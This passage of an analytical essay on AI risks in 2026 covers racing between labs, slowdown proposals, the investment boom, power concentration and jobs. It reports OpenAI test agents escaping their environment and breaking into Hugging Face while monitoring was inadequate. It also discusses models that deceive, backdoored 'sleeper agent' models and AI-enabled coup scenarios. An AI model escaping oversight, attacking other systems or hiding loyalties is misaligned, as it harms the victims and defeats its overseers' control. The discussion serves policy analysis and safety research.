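The closest documented link between hurry and harm comes from a New York Times investigation, republished in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Their account also appears in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). OpenAI responded that it takes every safety concern seriously and has since slowed some of its development, according to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

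Better monitoring would probably have helped. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. It is less certain that competition set the timetable, since a company without rivals would also have launch dates and investors to please. But Joshua Saxe, an executive at another security company, told the Times that OpenAI seemed more focused on beating competitors than on protecting its systems. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one company's managers.

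The intrusion did little damage, so the case is much stronger evidence that a rushed schedule can weaken safety than that the race has already done severe harm.

### Aviation and social media

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model releases, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that the company moved from launch to launch without enough caution. He wants AI labs to adopt the kind of layered protections used in aviation and nuclear power, according to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026).

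Narayanan and Kapoor also use aviation as an example and contrast it with social media. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying is extremely safe. A crash kills the airline's own customers, investigators usually find the cause, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. Social media companies compete just as fiercely, but any harm to a teenager's mental health builds up over years and has many possible causes, so a company that ignores it may lose nothing.

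Aviation shows that competition need not ruin safety, though competitive pressure can still weaken it. Boeing rushed its 737 Max to market to compete with a new Airbus model, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The American regulator then grounded the plane for 20 months, and the crashes and grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion. This correction was possible because everyone could see the crashes and knew who had built the plane.

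AI products fall at different points between aviation and social media. Driverless taxis are close to aviation, since a crash is visible and it is obvious whose car was involved. Chatbots that worsen a delusion are closer to social media. An agent that breaks into another company may be close to aviation once someone identifies it, but the victim first has to notice the attack and find out whose agent it was.

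### When developers held back

Developers have sometimes held back to their own disadvantage. Anthropic chose not to release a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also describes a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good safety practices because job candidates ask for them. That may well happen with practices candidates can see, such as publishing research, but it is less likely with monitoring inside a test environment, which they can't see.

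The US government imposed some delays that look voluntary. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI postponed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities similar to theirs. Nolan reports that the Trump administration imposed these restrictions with few published rules. The delays show that a government can slow a release, but they are little evidence of what the companies would have done on their own.

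OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is better evidence of restraint. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the pause covered only parts of OpenAI's work on advanced models, and the company still released GPT-6 Astra in September. By the end of that month, it had paused training of its most advanced model and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). OpenAI did slow down despite competitive pressure, but only after an accident, and it kept selling new products in the meantime.

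### The calls to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that it had 1,224 signatures and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a coordinated slowdown would need, such as ways to verify compliance, but they did not ask any company to slow down.

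In September Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, and proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
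3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous ones would behave. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two to study them. He worries partly about AI that improves itself, but also that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That much damage would pass the financial threshold for a catastrophe on the five-level scale. Amodei sees unreleased models, but he gives no calculation to support this forecast.

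State politicians have pressed AI companies to slow down together without waiting for a treaty. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind what they call the three strongest state laws on advanced AI asked the companies to agree on a joint framework for pacing development. The federal government has been much less willing to seek a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause because China won't.

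### Whether restraint serves the labs

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but objects that every one of his proposals helps Anthropic. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and already does much of the testing that it wants governments to require of its rivals. Amodei also wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares in the company to the public. Karpf expects embedded evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. Bank supervisors can do their job because the state sends them and can fine the bank, whereas an evaluator whom Anthropic lets in may hope to work there one day.

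Karpf's point about evaluators seems right, and it is a good reason for governments to appoint and protect them. His point about motives is weaker, because a speed limit would help the leader keep its lead but could still make everyone safer, just as a large airline may gain from safety rules that a small one can't afford. Motives matter more for predicting whether a company will keep its word when the rule becomes inconvenient.

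Conduct is a better test than motive, particularly when a company has to give something up to show restraint and no law requires it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so it has kept the promise it could keep without anyone else's help. OpenAI's record is more mixed. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, says it tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Altman postponed selling OpenAI's shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If OpenAI can raise that much privately, it gives up less by delaying the public sale.

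### The White House Accord

Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) accepted a common set of precautions on September 29, 2026, when they joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of protection:

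- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, though Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

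If all six companies hire auditors, none falls behind by doing so, but the Accord, which Amodei called only "a start", is too weak to remove the pressure to hurry. It sets no limit on speed, so a company can comply fully and still release as early as it likes. A company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no fine. The first deadlines have not yet passed, so it is also too early to know whether the Accord will improve safety at all.

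### The investment race

Competition also affects how much companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest a combined total of up to about $740 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to figures in *Fortune* in October. Most of the increase is for AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in building too slowly and missing superintelligence. Each company can therefore decide to build more than it expects to need, for fear that a rival will have enough computers when it doesn't.

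The companies at first paid for most of this out of their profits, but they increasingly borrow. The Bank of England reported in December 2025 that, by some industry estimates, spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Next Web reported that by October 2026 this spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more than their businesses brought in.

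Many people who have never bought an AI company's shares are exposed to them through pensions and funds. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth "rides on those same equities". One-third is about the portion of household wealth held in shares of every kind. If Axios means all shares, those tied to AI make up 40% of that third, or about 13% of household wealth.

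### How disappointment could become a recession

The value of these shares depends on profits the companies have yet to make. OpenAI was seeking money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion. Karpf cites Anthropic's claim that its potential market is worth $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual output. AI would have to do a very large part of the world's paid work to earn sums like that, and the ability to do that much work is close to the definition of AGI.

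This is one harm that becomes more likely if AGI is far off. Present-day AI could still be a very good business, but it may not earn enough to repay investors whose investments assumed AI would transform the economy. AGI wouldn't guarantee their profits either. If several companies sell equally good systems, or people can download one almost as good, competition may pass most of the gains to customers.

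Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion and borrows $6 billion of it. If customers pay only half what the company expected and the data centre is therefore worth $5 billion, the shareholders lose their whole $4 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. The company stops building, so electricians and chipmakers lose work. The lenders become more cautious and may refuse loans to businesses unrelated to AI.

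Households would cut their spending too. American households own roughly $180 trillion, so if shares tied to AI are 13% of that and lose half their value, the loss is about $12 trillion. A common rule of thumb is that people spend about three cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. That would reduce annual spending by about $360 billion, or slightly over 1% of American GDP, before counting the cuts in investment. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households over $20 trillion and reduce GDP growth by about two percentage points.

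### Central banks and earlier booms

The Bank of England judged in December 2025 that American shares were close to their most expensive since the dot-com bubble, and warned that losses on loans could make a fall in prices more dangerous. Jerome Powell, then the chair of the Federal Reserve, had sounded calmer that October, pointing out that today's highly valued companies have real earnings, unlike many dot-com companies. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, noted that AI investment had risen by less than 0.4% of American GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2% during the dot-com boom, and that companies had borrowed little to pay for it.

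The reassuring assessments have held up less well than the warning. The four largest investors' planned spending rose by about $330 billion between 2025 and 2026, or roughly 1% of American GDP, though some of that money goes abroad. Debt has also become more important. Powell's point about earnings is still a good one, since companies with large profits from advertising and cloud computing can survive a bad investment that would bankrupt a startup.

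Judging by earlier booms, the damage from a crash depends more on debt than on how far share prices fall. The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 78% between 2000 and 2002, but the American recession of 2001 was short and mild. The housing crash did far more damage, raising unemployment to 10%, because banks had borrowed heavily to invest in mortgages. Much of the AI debt is owed to bondholders, insurers and private lending funds, which are less prone to sudden runs than banks. That makes a repeat of 2008 less likely, but outsiders know little about the private funds or how much they owe to banks.

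A boom can also leave useful infrastructure behind. The railways that British investors overbuilt in the 1840s carried passengers for generations, and the fibre-optic cables laid in the 1990s later carried cheap internet traffic. The AI boom may leave less, because chips make up much of a data centre's cost and can become obsolete within several years, though the buildings and power lines will last longer.

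### Whether a fall in share prices is a harm

On January 27, 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. If that counted as a financial loss on the five-level scale, it would be nearly six times the threshold for a catastrophe, but no factories closed or savings accounts disappeared that day. Investors had lowered their expectations of Nvidia's future profits, and many of those who lost money had gained far more in the previous two years.

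A fall in share prices is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself. It becomes a grave harm when someone has to sell their pension savings at the bottom, or loses a job because spending has collapsed. Even after the mild recession of 2001, American unemployment rose from about 4% to 6.3% by the middle of 2003. A rise of the same size today would put nearly 4 million more people out of work. Most of them would have had no say in how much companies in the race spent on data centres, and losing their livelihood could harm them severely.

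Such a recession could happen without superintelligence, as long as investors had expected something like it. But it would not show that AI systems are dangerous, because betting too much on railways or houses can also cause a recession.

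## Concentration of economic and political power

The investment boom is leaving a few companies with most of the world's AI computers, whether or not it ends in a recession. Concentrated power can last much longer than a recession, which usually ends within a couple of years, because the people who hold power can use it to prevent others from taking it away.

### When power becomes a harm

Market power is a company's ability to raise prices, lower quality or shut out rivals without losing many customers. A company that wins most of a market with a better product doesn't harm its customers unless they want to leave and can't. Even then, the harm is mostly financial, so market power alone is rarely a severe harm.

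Political influence is the ability to change what officials decide. A company that tells a senator her bill won't work may well improve the bill. Influence becomes harmful when the company uses it to shift risks onto people who don't have similar access to the senator.

Coercive power is the ability to make people obey by threatening them with violence, prison or ruin. Every state needs some of it, but it becomes a harm when its holders no longer have to answer to courts or voters. That harm could reach the top of the five-level scale in the form of authoritarian lock-in. Market power and political influence are most dangerous when they help someone get coercive power, for instance if a government gains control of the few companies able to watch everybody.

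### Why AI favours large companies

Training a model is expensive, but serving each additional customer costs little. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $100. The larger company can charge less or spend the difference on a better model. It also gets more prompts and corrections to learn from.

Chips are scarce, and Nvidia has secured much of the advanced capacity for making them, according to 财联社's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026). One of Nvidia's best chips sells for about $30,000, and the company's profit margin is 75%, about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. If that margin applies to the chip, it costs about $7,500 to make and would sell for about $16,700 at the competitor's margin. Buyers would then be paying about $13,000 more than they would at that margin, though part of the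 difference pays for Nvidia's research.

Large companies can also reach users more easily, since they can add a chatbot to software that people already use. Google paid other companies more than $26 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers, which a startup with an equally good product couldn't afford to do. An American judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

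No single figure covers chips, data centres and models. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about 60%, while 财联社 puts its share of the market for specialised AI chips, called accelerators, at about 90%. Both figures could be right, because Google and Amazon make many chips for their own data centres. Epoch AI tracks who owns the chips. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives figures for cloud computing, which means renting out computers. For models, the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated business spending in late 2025, and the analytics firm Similarweb counted visits to chatbot websites in January 2026.

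| Market | Largest shares | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators, August 2026 | Nvidia 90% | |
| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together | 63% in early 2024 |
| Cloud computing, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 29%, 20% and 13% a year before |
| Business spending on models, late 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | OpenAI 50% in 2023 |
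| Visits to chatbot websites, January 2026 | ChatGPT 65%, Gemini 21% | ChatGPT 87% a year before |

American regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and regulators call any market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Nvidia's share alone gives the accelerator market a score of at least 8,100. The market for AI models, measured by business spending, scores at least 2,770, but cloud computing scores only about 1,360.

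### Rivals, falling prices and open-weight models

A concentrated market can still be competitive if the leader can quickly lose its place. OpenAI's share of business spending on models nearly halved in two years. The price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 also fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. A company with secure market power would have had little reason to cut prices that far.

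Open-weight models make it even harder to exploit customers. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. The gap in cybersecurity is about twice as long. A company that doubled its prices would soon have to compete with a model that is free to download and roughly as good as the one it sold three months earlier.

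Even Nvidia has more competition than its market share suggests. In June, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) described its dominance as spreading from training models to running them. But The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that smaller rivals were winning over customers even before Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the autumn. OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips, and Anthropic has tied roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to them, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. Both companies will therefore depend less on Nvidia but more on Google, which sells a competing model.

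The evidence against concentration is therefore strong for models but weaker for the computers that run them. Anyone can download Kimi, but serving it to millions of people takes data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. The owners still compete, so customers who dislike one company's terms can go elsewhere. The joint market share of the three largest cloud companies rose from 61% to 63% in the two years to late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), but has since fallen back to 61%. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

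### Lobbying, elections and dependence

Political influence is cheap by the standards of these companies. Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025. That year Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million. That is about 0.02% of what the four biggest investors in AI plan to invest in 2026. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's RAISE Act.

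AI companies don't all spend money on the same political goals. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour regulating AI. The industry doesn't always get what it wants either. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, even though much of the industry had wanted the ban. But New York cut the maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act from $10 million to $1 million after technology companies had lobbied against the bill. Nobody can tell how much the lobbying contributed to that change. Even when AI companies fund opposing candidates, the winner may owe something to one of the companies.

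A supplier can also gain influence without spending anything on politics, if a government comes to rely on it and can't quickly replace it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible.

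On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a possible saboteur, or to use a law on essential industries to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Three days later, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

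The government had reason to complain about Anthropic's power, since nobody elected the company to decide how the country fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces too much uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. But the company had much less control than the word "veto" suggests. The district court found that Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Its real power was to refuse to sell Claude or to train later versions differently.

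The state's power over the firm was much greater. Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon still required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which suggests the government depended on the company but expected to be able to replace it fairly soon.

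The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing authorised work, as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The dissenting judge thought the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court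 to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

The case may matter most for its effect on other suppliers. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Although competition keeps a government from depending on one supplier, it doesn't protect citizens from the government, which needs only one supplier to agree to its demands. It will find that supplier more easily if they have all seen what can happen to a company that refuses.

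### Why rulers need other people

To put down a protest, a ruler needs people to identify, arrest and guard the protesters, and any of those people may refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days.

A ruler who can replace people with AI gives fewer people the chance to refuse an order. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the plot has a 12% chance of succeeding. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to 59%. This example is simplified, because real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and some plots survive a few refusals.

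Surveillance also used to require many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers, together about one for every 60 inhabitants. A government that wanted to read everything 50 million people write, at 1,000 words each per day, would need over 400,000 people reading for eight hours a day. Falling prices for language models protect customers from a monopoly, but they also make this kind of surveillance cheaper. At 7 cents per million tokens, a model could read the same text for about $5,000 a day.

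Such a program would make many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a population of 50 million, that would be 500,000 people. This would make it a poor tool for catching criminals, but a government that mainly wants people to be afraid might accept those errors.

The government would also need access to what people write, which is easier to get in some countries than in others. Even in the United States, agencies can buy data that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. This loophole is older than AI, but Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes closing it because AI makes the data much more revealing.

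### Face recognition and protest

The best evidence that AI helps a government suppress dissent comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local officials bought more face recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

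To test whether face recognition reduced unrest, the economists looked at weather that makes protests more likely, for example because people are more willing to go outside. Such weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought a lot of face recognition technology. This design is better than comparing protest numbers alone, because local officials don't control the weather. But it can't fully separate the effect of the cameras from that of other measures the same officials may have taken, such as tighter policing. Surveillance also didn't end protest in China, where crowds in several cities demonstrated against covid restrictions in November 2022.

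Democracies use the same technology, though with more legal limits. American immigration agents have an app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a face with government photographs. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used it more than 100,000 times. In a court declaration that month, a Minnesota woman who had been following agents' vehicles said that an agent addressed her by name and told her they had facial recognition. Three days later she lost her membership of a programme for trusted travellers. The timing doesn't prove that the match was the reason, but the possibility alone could discourage others from watching the police.

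Face recognition doesn't always deter protesters. In 2025, Hungary, whose democracy had already weakened considerably, banned Pride marches and allowed the police to use face recognition to identify participants. By most estimates, well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they would not penalise those who attended. A government can use face recognition to identify protesters, but officials still have to decide whether to punish them, which is harder when the crowd is very large.

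### What an AI-enabled coup would require

Coups already happen without AI, and the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make coups possible for a very small group, even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Developers could give AI systems a secret loyalty that tests don't detect. A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup.

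The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, so it is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. These systems would not need to be better than people at nearly everything, however, and OpenAI's rating of Astra suggests that models may already be close in hacking. Some of the steps are possible now:

| Step | With present-day AI |
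|---|---|
| Identify protesters and critics | Possible, and police already do it |
| Search a population's messages | Possible, with many errors |
| Disable an opponent's computers | Possible against weak targets, uncertain against well-defended ones |
| Replace officials who process payments or permits | Partly possible, but people still have to handle exceptions |
| Build a secret loyalty into a model | Partly possible, but only for simple behaviour |
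| Attack opponents with autonomous drones | Partly possible, but people have to supply and launch them |
| Hold streets, prisons and ministries without soldiers | Needs far more capable AI and robots |
| Plan a coup better than experienced officers | Needs far more capable AI, as far as public evidence shows |

The evidence on secret loyalty comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This shows that developers can hide a simple trigger in a model, but it would be much harder to build a model that helps a plotter for months without being noticed.

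Present-day AI therefore seems unlikely to let a handful of people overthrow a strong state. A more realistic danger is that it helps a leader who already controls the army and police stay in power. Such a leader needs AI for only the first few steps in the table, because loyal people can do the rest. Amodei worries that an automated drone army would obey an unlawful order that trained soldiers might refuse, though he admits that this sounds like science fiction today.

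### Whether concentrated power can be undone

Governments have broken up or taken over very powerful companies before. Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining around 1880, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, gave up its local companies in 1984, ten years after the government sued it. The East India Company, one of Amodei's examples of a company with the powers of a state, ruled much of India until 1858. The British government took over only after a huge rebellion, and Indians remained under foreign rule for another 89 years.

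These remedies took years or decades, whereas the leading AI model can change in a few months. This delay matters less if competitors overtake the leader anyway. In September 2025 the judge in the Google search case refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had become a new source of competition.

Companies lost their power because a stronger state took it from them, whereas dictatorships have often ended because people refused to go on serving them. In the Philippines in 1986, much of the army deserted Ferdinand Marcos after a rigged election. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces let 70,000 people march without firing on them. No present-day government can automate its police and army, but one that could would be harder to remove than either the companies or these dictatorships.

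People who hold power can make themselves hard to remove. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes an expert from the survey by Saeri and colleagues who called centralised power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. That is a good reason to protect courts, elections and rival suppliers early, while they can still restrain the most powerful company or official.

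### Fewer developers or more

Models of racing suggest that fewer developers might take fewer risks, but each would hold more power. This conflict is sharpest for a single national project, which would end the race at home but give a few officials exclusive access to the best systems. Davidson and colleagues describe such access as one route to a coup. They recommend that developers share advanced systems with several parties, and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Buying from several suppliers requires several capable developers, who will probably compete.

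Licensing has a similar problem. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that keeping dangerous models out of circulation would eventually give governments continuing authority over what people may build, publish and research. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an early sign. They also note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The encryption example supports their case for caution, but it also shows that a democracy can reverse such controls.

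Releasing open-weight models spreads power most widely, but it also gives criminals access to them. An agreement between companies to slow AI development keeps all of them in business, but it is also an agreement not to compete, and the companies could use the same meetings to protect their prices. A government would have to supervise the agreement, which would give power back to the state.

Amodei proposes letting the government block a model after independent tests, but only for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The process would include safeguards against political favouritism. He would also give courts and legislatures oversight of autonomous weapons, ban the weapons' domestic use, and give people who face government action access to AI as good as the government's. Limiting the grounds for blocking a model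 is sensible, since an official without such limits could block one because its maker had criticised the president.

Rules about how developers must behave generally create less of a conflict than rules about who may develop AI. A testing rule that binds every company eases the pressure to hurry without requiring anyone to leave the market. But testing is a fixed cost, and a $10 million audit that is trivial for Google could bankrupt a startup that has raised $20 million. California's law mostly avoids this problem by covering only models trained with an enormous amount of computing, but this means it also does not cover a small model with one dangerous skill.

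## Jobs, public information and harms that add up

Concentrated power is most dangerous when somebody uses it on purpose. AI could also weaken a society without anyone intending it, if enough people lose their jobs or can no longer tell what is true. People have forecast both problems for several years, so we can now compare the forecasts with what researchers have measured.

### What has happened to jobs

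In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. By mid-2026 nothing close to that had happened to American workers as a whole. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6%. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that a language model could do or greatly speed up. The sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, so it overstates national employment growth.

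The youngest workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the 40% of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing staff, and base pay did not change similarly.

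This doesn't mean that one young person in five is out of work, because the gap also widens when young people switch from exposed jobs to other jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten of the first group switch to the other jobs. The totals become 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although everybody still has a job. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2% below its November 2022 level, while employment in every older group had grown.

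It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Higher interest rates are another possible cause, but *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that they don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them, which is the best evidence that AI is at least partly responsible.

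Meng and Chen (2026) give a reason for caution in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Using public employer records from 21 states, they found that young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to older workers' by the end of 2025. The same calculation gives about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for the 2008–09 recession, long before generative AI. In those recessions older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, which doesn't seem to have happened this time. But a national household survey gives a relative fall of 12% or only 2%, depending on the method.

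The best study that observes who uses AI found no effect on pay or hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of Danish workers to official employment records. The surveys covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, according to Marginal Revolution's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Two years after ChatGPT's release, the study ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. The result also holds for heavy users and early-career jobs, according to the University of Chicago's summary, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

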